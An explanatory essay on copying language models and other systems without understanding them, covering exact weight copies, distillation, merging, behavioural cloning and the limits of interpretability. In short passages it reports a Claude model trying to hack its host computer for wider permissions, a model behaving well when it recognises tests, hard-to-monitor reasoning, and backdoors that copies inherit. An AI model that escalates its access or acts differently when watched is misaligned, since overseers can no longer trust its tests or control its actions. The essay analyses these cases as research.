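# Copying Capable Systems Without Understanding Them

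## Four ways to copy a system without understanding it

Copying a capable system means making a second system that does some or all of what the first one does. The first system may be a language model (a program that continues text, which developers train further to answer questions and carry out tasks), a person at work, or in principle a brain. Developers copy models because a smaller version costs less to run and because imitating a competitor's abilities costs less than developing them. The copier can often succeed without knowing how the original works.

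A baker who knows that a spoonful of sourdough starter will raise a loaf overnight has functional knowledge, which is knowledge of what a system does. A microbiologist who knows which yeasts and bacteria live in the starter and how they make gas can also predict what would happen to it at 60 degrees, even if nobody has tried it. This is mechanistic understanding, an account of the internal steps by which a system produces its behaviour, good enough to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Without this understanding, the baker can still give a friend a spoonful that will raise the friend's bread, but any mould in the jar will be passed on too.

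The developers of language models are roughly in the baker's position. Anthropic publishes research on the internals of its Claude models on a site called *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which introduces the subject by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another. Developers understand the training procedure, because they wrote it. Amodei compares them to gardeners, who choose the plant, the soil and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape that grows.

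### What a language model consists of

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A modern model stores billions of these weights, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. Activations are the numbers that the neurons produce while the network processes a particular input, so they change from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same.

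Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", for instance, it might give "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

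A base model is a model that someone trains further to make another model. Its developer has usually trained it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights as they are and learns a small change to add to them. If one layer has a table W of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer then uses W + BA. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

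*The Story So Far*, a survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a person who has a model's weights can see every neuron, every connection and which neurons activate when the model answers a question. It is harder to explain what all the multiplications do together.

### The exact copy as a baseline

The simplest way to copy a model is to copy the file that holds its weights. The Chinese company Alibaba has published the weights of its model Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up about 64 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can copy in minutes. With the same software and settings, the copy produces the same next-token probabilities as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences between types of chip.

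The duplicate therefore has all the original's strengths and faults, even if nobody understands the weights. It has the same alignment properties, meaning the features that make a system safe to rely on, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. It also gives the same wrong answers. If the original has a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), so does the duplicate. Test results carry over too, so an evaluator who has measured how often the original refuses does not have to measure it again.

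However, developers often run a model alongside separate programs, such as filters that screen what users type, and copying the weights does not copy these programs. A copy without the filters may be less safe than the original service, even though the model is identical.

An exact copy requires the model's file, and the developers of the strongest models keep theirs secret. An exact copy is also no smaller, cheaper or more skilled than the original. People use other methods when they cannot get the file or want a model that differs from the original, but those methods don't guarantee that the copy behaves like the original in every case.

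### What each route takes from the original

Behavioural cloning copies a demonstrator's actions. The copier records what the demonstrator does in many situations and trains a system to predict the action from the situation. A recording of a driver contains the road ahead and the angle of the steering wheel, but not the driver's reasons for turning.

In distillation, the copier sends inputs to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate its outputs. This resembles behavioural cloning with a model as the demonstrator, except that the copier can ask the teacher anything, as often as the budget allows. With enough access, the copier can also collect the teacher's probabilities, which show how close it came to choosing a different word. Companies that covertly copy a competitor's model by querying its public service rely on distillation.

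In model merging, the copier takes the weights of two or more models and calculates a new set from them, usually without any training. In the simplest case, each new weight is the average of the corresponding weights in two models. The models generally need to come from the same base model, so that weights in the same position do comparable jobs.

Brain emulation copies the structure of a particular brain by scanning it, recording its neurons and their connections, and building a computer model from the recording. The model is meant to behave like the person because it reproduces that structure, without anyone training it to imitate them.

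| Route | What the copier takes | What the copier needs | What the copier can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The whole weights file | The file | Training, and any knowledge of what the weights do |
| Behavioural cloning | Actions | Recordings of a demonstrator | The demonstrator's reasons |
| Distillation | Outputs | A way to query the teacher | The teacher's weights |
| Model merging | Weights | Files of compatible models | The original training data |
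| Brain emulation | Structure | A detailed scan and working models of neurons | A theory of how the brain thinks |

The problems caused by not understanding a system depend on what is copied. Someone who works from its actions or outputs knows how it behaves only in the situations the data cover. Copying its weights or structure reproduces every part, but the copier doesn't know which part does what and so can't choose to leave out a faulty one.

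### The pace of copying and the pace of explanation

Merging takes little computation. To average two models the size of Qwen3-32B, a computer reads 128 gigabytes, does one addition and one division per weight, and writes 64 gigabytes. Reading and writing take most of the time, and the job needs no specialised chip.

Distillation costs more, because the teacher has to write the training text and the student has to train on it. An experiment on a different problem gives some idea of the training cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of fault in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 data-centre chip, checked its scores on public safety tests, and tried to improve them. The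 agents were repairing a model rather than distilling one, and a whole project takes many attempts, but both processes involve further training of an existing model. The test scores determined whether a fix had worked, so the agents could succeed without explaining what had changed inside the model. The best of their methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A very large student needs far more chips and time, but its developer can estimate the cost in advance.

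No one can make such an estimate for a full explanation of a model. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, had made real progress by the time of Amodei's essay. Researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at around 3 per cent. Researchers had also traced circuits, or chains of features, but only a small number and by hand. In one, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits.

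On this basis, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. He gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the diagnostic tools were ready.

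Neither deadline has passed, so the forecast is still open, but two leading teams have since changed their aims. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards that goal, both their own and that of others. They found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which is how large models act in complex environments and reason at length. Near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach" to them.

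Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, an easier substitute for understanding its mechanisms, may be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), titled the opening section of his essay *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand".

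Partial knowledge can also mislead. *The Story So Far* describes cases where the model Claude Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain wider permissions. Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When they blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risky actions that it should not take. Anyone who knew only the labels would have expected the opposite, so a list of labelled parts is far from enough to predict untested behaviour.

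Cammarata is more hopeful about the field. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread their early evidence and that networks are much less tangled than most people believed. He separates the "poles" of each neuron, and in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B he estimates that about 90 per cent of them have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The two figures do not measure a rate of progress, because they come from different models and tools and the newer one depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can identify many more of a network's parts than they thought, but they would still have to work out how those parts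 combine in situations nobody has tried.

On the strict definition, copying is far ahead of understanding. A merge is complete within an hour, while no laboratory has a full mechanistic account of any leading model. The gap is narrower for specific questions. Lindsey describes investigations into why Claude models broke into real computer systems, which often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted. Tools that read out such concepts are improving, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report progress on one of them in *Circuits Updates*. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire among four outside organisations that would evaluate its models. Someone who copies a model may get a useful answer to a particular question about the copy, but not a guarantee about everything else.

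### When engineering runs ahead of theory

One can accept all of this without being alarmed, because people have often built things before they could explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824. Aspirin had been on sale for some seventy years when pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Such cases are hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that the present lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and a footnote to his own essay lists economies among the systems that people sometimes control and understand only in principle. In the discussion below the Google DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the great majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work that proceeds without a deep theory.

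The post gives a good example. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a steering vector for this recognition, which is a direction in the model's activations that shifts its behaviour towards some trait. When they subtracted the vector, the measured rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. As Nanda and colleagues stress, the researchers made a broken test useful again with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

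The same case shows where the comparison with steam engines fails. Builders who lacked a theory could rely on trial because an engine's performance under test was a fair guide to its performance in the mine. Tests are a weaker guide to how a language model will behave, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test and users can phrase a request in a practically unlimited number of ways. Amodei notes that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals, is to try it. A copy that has passed ten thousand tests may still fail on a new input, and without mechanistic understanding nobody can predict which one.

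Boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, and engineers could learn from the wreckage because a burst boiler is impossible to miss and destroys only what is near it. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and by then it may be in every copy made from the same file. Working without a theory is easiest to defend when a copy does limited work under supervision and its mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed. It is much harder to defend when a copy acts on its own inside other people's computer systems.

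## Deciding what the copy must keep

Someone who cannot tell which parts of a system are worth keeping can still list the behaviours the copy must reproduce and those it must not have, then measure the original and the copy against that list.

It helps to write this list before copying starts. Someone who distils an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) may need the teacher's tool calls and failed attempts as well as its final answers, and cannot collect them after access to the teacher has ended. Some of the comparisons below also require training extra models alongside the copy. A developer who chooses the tests after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the copy passes.

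### Seven classes of property

| Class | Meaning | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Skill at a task | Share of exam questions answered correctly |
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests while answering harmless ones | Pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless |
| Disposition | How a model chooses when goals conflict | An agent that can meet its deadline only by deleting someone else's files |
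| Conditional behaviour | Behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances | The same prompts with and without a suspected trigger |
| Robustness to attack | Whether refusals hold when users try to get round them | Attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer |
| Calibration and abstention | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the model declines when it is likely to be wrong | Share of correct answers among those given as "90 per cent sure" |
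| Legible reasoning | Written reasoning that a person can follow and that reflects how the model reached its answer | Whether the answer changes when a tester alters a step |

A refusal test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Disposition is a separate class because it matters even when nobody asks for anything harmful. For example, if a user wants a report by five o'clock, disposition affects what the model will do to finish on time.

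Conditional behaviour can be harmless, such as answering in French when the user writes in French, but it also includes backdoors. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a model to refuse whenever a particular set of common words appeared in the prompt. It refused 99 per cent of prompts containing these words and 5.5 per cent of the same prompts without them, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen an almost normal model.

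Whether a model declines to answer at the right times depends on how well calibrated its confidence is. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining to answer. Under a classic rule that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents, the model here should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 80 per cent. A copy that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 60 per cent of the time will answer when it should hand the question to a person.

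A student may pick up a teacher's confident tone without the skill that justified it. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why this gap can widen in agents. The student's own mistakes lead it into situations the teacher rarely met, and these mistakes add up over a long task. The student is also less capable, so a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher is too optimistic in situations the teacher could handle but the student can't. But their survey, which has a core collection of 120 papers, concludes that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". They found no paper in the collection that checked how well confidence predicted success at the whole task on the student's own runs. Anyone who copies an agent should therefore measure the copy's calibration rather than assume it matches the original's.

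### The retention assumption

Developers usually judge a distilled model by a headline score, such as its accuracy on an exam or the share of tasks it completes. If the student matches the teacher on this score, they often infer that it has also kept the teacher's other relevant capabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) calls this inference the "retention assumption". It can be wrong because a score is an average on one measure over one set of questions. Two models can reach the same average by getting different questions right, and they can behave quite differently on anything outside the set.

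Suppose an original and its copy each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they miss the same 100 questions, both are right on the other 900. If they never miss the same question, exactly one of them is wrong on 200 questions, and both are right on only 800.

| | Same errors | Unrelated errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Only the original right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
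| Only the copy right | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The middle column shows what to expect on average if the two models' errors are unrelated. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule that if two models have the same accuracy a, the share of questions both get right lies between 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and a. At 60 per cent accuracy, the overlap could be as small as 20 per cent.

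The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If the 1,000 questions are harmful requests and each model refuses 900, the 100 that the copy answers may all be ones that the original refused. A filter that the developer built around the original's known failures would then catch none of the copy's failures.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models compressed to save memory, for example by storing each weight less precisely. Even where accuracy stayed about the same, some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. They called these changes "flips".

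*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies to find a statistic that estimates how many decisions changed. A decision counts as changed when the most likely next token is different. The best estimate came from total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. If the original gives "Paris" 95 per cent and "Lyon" 5 per cent, and the copy gives them 91 and 9, the total variation is 4 per cent. Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the share of changed tokens (the median ratio was 1.05), so an average of 4 per cent means that roughly 4 in 100 choices differ.

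Developers more often report KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Felicio compared pairs of compression methods measured on different models and texts, where one method changed at least 10 per cent more decisions than the other. In 11 per cent of cases, KL divergence was better for the method that changed more decisions, while total variation was better for that method in 1 per cent. A changed token may be a harmless synonym or the first word of a refusal, and neither statistic shows which changes matter.

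A distilled student can differ more from the original than a compressed model can, because it learns from examples instead of starting with the original's weights. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found large mismatches in image classifiers even when student and teacher had the same design, so the student's smaller size cannot explain every mismatch. They distinguished fidelity, how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well it does on new data. Some of their students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the student fails to copy the teacher perfectly.

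*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a similar split in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Distillation raised the smallest models' average scores by up to 10 per cent, but on mathematics problems the more accurate students did not agree with their teachers significantly more often. Good students also did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. The team measured this by overlap in wording, a crude test because two sound solutions can use different words. Still, a developer who needs the teacher's way of reasoning cannot infer from a good score that the student has kept it.

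### Distillation as a lossy projection

Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. A shadow is a familiar example. A ball and an upright cylinder lit from above both cast round shadows, so nobody can tell from the shadow which object made it. Training and testing likewise deal with a few observable features of the teacher, such as its final answers, so a student can match all of these and still differ from the teacher in everything else.

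To put a number on the difference, Wang defines an off-metric loss for each capability c that the headline score does not measure:

Δ_c(T, S; D_c) = the average, over inputs x drawn from D_c, of d_c( φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x) )

T is the teacher and S is the student. D_c is the stress distribution, a collection of inputs on which the capability matters. φ_c(T, x) is what a tester observes about that capability when the teacher receives input x, and d_c measures how far apart two such observations are. The tester gives both models the same difficult inputs, scores the difference on each one, and averages the scores.

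For refusal, D_c might be 500 requests close to the line between harmful and harmless. φ_c is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, and d_c is 1 if the teacher and student differ and 0 if they match. If they differ on 60 requests, the loss is 60/500, or 0.12. If the student refused 30 of those 60 and the teacher refused the other 30, their refusal rates would be identical, so comparing the rates would miss the change. The tester should also run the teacher twice on the same requests, because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes refuse a request on one run and answer it on the other.

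The choice of D_c matters as much as the formula. If D_c contained only everyday requests about recipes and spreadsheets, both models would answer nearly all of them and the loss would be close to zero.

Wang proposes that everyone who publishes a distilled model add a Distillation Loss Statement, a short account of what changed between teacher and student. It has eight entries: the intended use, the headline score, the other capabilities that matter for this use, the teacher signals used to preserve them, the stress distributions, the losses observed or left unmeasured, the losses accepted and why, and what users should conclude. For a student that answers questions about medicines, the headline score might be accuracy on a pharmacy exam. The most important other capability might be referring uncertain cases to a pharmacist, and the stress distribution might be questions that leave out the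 patient's age or the other medicines they take. If the student referred fewer of these cases than the teacher did, its developer would have to report this and justify releasing the student anyway.

Wang sets no universal thresholds because a calibration error tolerable in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. This is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to judge which losses are acceptable. The statement can also cover only the capabilities that someone thought of. Because it mainly concerns what the copy loses, a developer could fill it in conscientiously and never look for a backdoor that the student had inherited.

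### Four outcomes and the controls that separate them

For any property on the list, copying can end in four ways. The copy may keep a property the copier wants, lose it, inherit an unwanted property from the original, or gain a property the original never had.

Testing the original and the copy is not enough to tell where a property came from. A distilled student starts from a base model that has properties of its own, and any further training can change them. Three comparisons help to separate these influences:

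- **The untouched base model** shows what was there before the copying began.
- **The same training on neutral data** uses the same base model and the same amount of training, but on ordinary text that the teacher did not write. It shows what further training does by itself.
- **A student of a clean teacher** goes through the same distillation with a teacher that lacks the property in question. It shows what distillation does when there is nothing of that kind to pass on.

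| Outcome | Original | Copy | What the controls add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Has it | Has it | If the base model and the clean teacher's student lack it, it came from the teacher |
| Lost | Has it | Lacks it | If the base model had it and training on neutral data also removes it, the training is to blame |
| Inherited though unwanted | Has it | Has it | The same evidence as for a kept property |
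| Newly created | Lacks it | Has it | If the base model lacks it and training on neutral data also produces it, the training created it |

The same evidence shows that a copy has kept a wanted property or inherited an unwanted one, so only the copier's list of what to keep can tell the two apart. The controls also help a developer decide what to do next. Suppose a base model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, the teacher 95 per cent and the student 60 per cent. If training the base model on neutral data also lowers its rate to 60 per cent, a different teacher is unlikely to help. If the rate stays at 80 per cent, the developer should look at what the teacher wrote.

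Mansurov and colleagues' experiments show how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They trained a teacher model on questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam, and had it write sequences of numbers. A small student model trained only on these numbers scored 29.80 per cent on the exam, against 26.26 per cent for its base model. Another student, trained the same way on numbers from a teacher that had not trained on the exam, scored 28.28 per cent. Only the 1.52-point difference between the students could reflect exam knowledge passed on through the numbers. That is three questions on a test of 198, and with a single training run, as in most of the team's experiments, it could easily be chance.

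On ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, the control strengthened the result. The clean teacher's student scored 2.56 points below the base model, while the exam-trained teacher's student scored 6.31 points above it. The 8.87-point gap is about 104 of the 1,172 questions.

Measuring agreement between teacher and student also requires a control. Stanton and colleagues point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75 and 95 per cent must agree on at least 70 per cent of questions, because both are often right. So they distilled a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement is no evidence that it copied its teacher.

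Every control except the untouched base model needs its own training run, and a teacher without the suspected fault may not exist. Someone who distils a competitor's model through its public service, for example, cannot get a version of that model without the fault. They could use a teacher of similar ability from another developer, but it will differ in many other ways, which weakens the comparison.

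### Why rebuilt software is easier to check

Programmers who rebuild old software also copy systems they may not understand, but they have a much better test. TechSpot's October 2026 article *Decompilation on Steroids* describes matching decompilation, in which a programmer or an AI agent writes new source code for a finished program. The goal is code that the original compiler, with the original settings, turns into a byte-for-byte copy of the program. A computer can check this, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading its work.

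Unfinished work is also easy to measure. In a rebuilt version of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, 83 per cent of the functions match the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. The developer can list the remaining 17 per cent and work through them.

An exact copy of a model's weights allows a similar check. Felicio downloaded one of her models from an unofficial site and confirmed that its files had the same digital fingerprints as the official release. Fingerprints are useless for checking a distilled student, because its weights differ from the teacher's even when it behaves well. The student also has no list of functions to compare one at a time.

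The remaining option is to compare outputs. TechSpot notes that AI agents can also do this with old and new versions of a bank's overnight processing programs. But a payment has one correct amount, whereas a language model accepts any text and can give many acceptable replies, so requiring identical wording can mislead. Some of Mansurov and colleagues' student models had inherited the teacher's refusals when the trigger appeared, but worded them differently. The teacher's exact sentence appeared in none of their replies, while another language model, acting as judge, counted refusals in up to 85.5 per cent of them. The judge agreed with human readers on 98 per cent of a sample of 50 replies, which is good but less exact than a byte-for-byte check.

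### Faults that the copy should not keep

A perfect copy would reproduce every bug in the original. That may suit people who want to preserve an old game, but someone copying a language model might want to lose some of its habits. If the original model refuses harmless questions, invents citations or sounds overconfident, a copy that differs in these ways may be an improvement. On this view, it is a mistake to count every difference as a loss.

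Wang accepts the objection and proposes sorting differences into harmful losses, acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and differences that nobody has measured. This answers the objection only if the developer names the intended corrections in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose student refuses fewer requests than the teacher can claim afterwards that the teacher refused too many.

A correction also needs its own test, because it can remove a wanted behaviour along with the fault. A developer who wants a student model for medical use to stop refusing ordinary questions about drug doses should check that it now answers them and still refuses to help someone plan a poisoning.

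## Behavioural cloning: copying what people do

A behavioural clone learns from many recorded pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. To use the clone, the copier gives it the current situation, carries out the action it predicts, and repeats this with the situation that results.

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that took in images of the road ahead and chose a steering direction for a van. The first version learned from simulated images, and a later one learned from a person's driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings hardly ever showed how to steer back from the edge. Pomerleau had to add altered images in which the van seemed to have drifted, paired with the steering that would correct the drift.

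Much of machine learning copies people in a similar way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators. But mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which picture the system sees next, whereas a car that steers wrongly changes what it sees a moment later.

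### How small mistakes add up

A copy's first mistake can take it into a situation that the demonstrator never faced. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the copy is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from what was recorded. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

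To see where the square comes from, suppose that a copy on course has a probability e of going wrong at each step, and that the task has T steps. If the copy never recovers from a mistake, its chance of still being on course after t steps is (1 − e)^t. The expected number of steps off course is therefore

[1 − (1 − e)] + [1 − (1 − e)²] + … + [1 − (1 − e)^T] ≈ e(1 + 2 + … + T) = eT(T + 1)/2

The approximation holds while eT is small. If the copy gets back on course before the next step, each mistake costs one step and the total is only eT. With e = 0.001, the expected numbers of steps off course are:

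| | 100-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| The copy never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| It recovers after five steps | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| It recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the average time spent off course for a copy that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't. Runs of the copy that never recovers also vary widely around that average. About 90 per cent of its 100-step runs contain no mistake, while the others spend about half their length off course. Someone who tests this copy by watching ten such runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

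The general bound is e times T squared, or 10 steps in the 100-step case. This is about twice the figure in the table because the bound counts every mistake as if it lasted the full length of the task. A second paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), gives a smaller upper bound for tasks that allow recovery. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the copy's extra cost is at most u times T times e.

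This second bound holds only if e is the copy's error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches, whereas the first bound uses its error rate in the demonstrator's situations. A driver's skill at getting off the verge doesn't help a copy trained only on recordings from the middle of the lane.

### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect the missing examples, which they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

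1. Record the demonstrator and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best on a separate check.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round of training used one lap, or about 1,000 recorded moments. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

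In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because no recording began from that position. DAgger added such positions to the data, and its best version travelled about 3,030 units on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300.

This method requires the demonstrator to stay available. The demonstrator must also judge the right action from a recording, without being in control, which is harder than doing the task. Some situations are too dangerous to set up with a real driver. No amount of labelling helps if the model is too simple to represent what the demonstrator does, because the guarantee depends on how well the best available model fits the combined data.

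### When the squared penalty shrinks and when it grows

For more than a decade, the squared penalty was a standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary cloning avoids this penalty under certain conditions. The copier has to train with the logarithmic loss, which is higher when the copy gives a lower probability to the demonstrator's actual action. Language model developers already use this loss.

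A longer demonstration contains more examples, so e can fall as the task gets longer, whereas the older analysis kept it fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of a copy departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run can depend on the number of demonstrated runs and not on their length. In the example above, about 9.5 per cent of 100-step runs contained a mistake. If 200-step runs had the same rate, the copy that never recovers would spend about 9.7 steps off course instead of 18.8. Doubling the length of the run would then double the number of steps off course rather than quadruple it.

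The proof assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the copy uses shared weights for every step instead of a separate model for each. If the demonstrator's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. The kart experiment probably broke the first assumption, because its controller was a simple linear formula applied to a tiny image. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict DAgger's success there.

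Copying can work much less well for actions such as steering angles, which can take any value in a range. A copy will almost never choose exactly the same angle as a person, though it can choose exactly the same word. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially, even in a system that would settle down if left alone.

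The proof uses two systems that behave like boats with different rudders. Each boat returns to its course if nobody touches the helm. Each skipper makes small corrections that suit their own boat but would push the other further and further off course. If a learner has too few recordings to tell which boat they came from, it can leave the helm alone, which is safe but imitates the skipper poorly, or it can copy the corrections and risk destabilising the boat.

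In the cases they construct, the error grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any learning method that uses only the recordings and produces a smooth policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) with at most a fixed amount of random noise. This is a worst case. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the clone's performance did not get worse with longer tasks.

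Simchowitz and colleagues also identify remedies, two of which helped in their simulations. A copy can choose several actions at a time and carry them all out before choosing again, or it can use a diffusion model, which generates actions with a more flexible kind of randomness. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, so it can help to record a demonstrator who starts from awkward positions. If the system is unstable to begin with, recordings alone may not be enough for any method.

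### Copying the wrong cause

A copy can also predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a copy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the copy brakes, so a copy that waits for the light doesn't brake. A copy that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians and drives better.

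De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but one also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the actions in recordings not used for training with almost no error. When the networks controlled the tasks and games themselves, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In *Pong*, it predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately than the other network did but played worse.

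The same pattern had appeared in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and his team, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reprint. One copy saw the car's recent path and the other didn't:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unused recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

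A copier who chose between these two by prediction error would have picked the car with nearly twice as many collisions. The problem can be seen only by letting the copy act. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the same warning sign, low error on the recordings but poor performance in use, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

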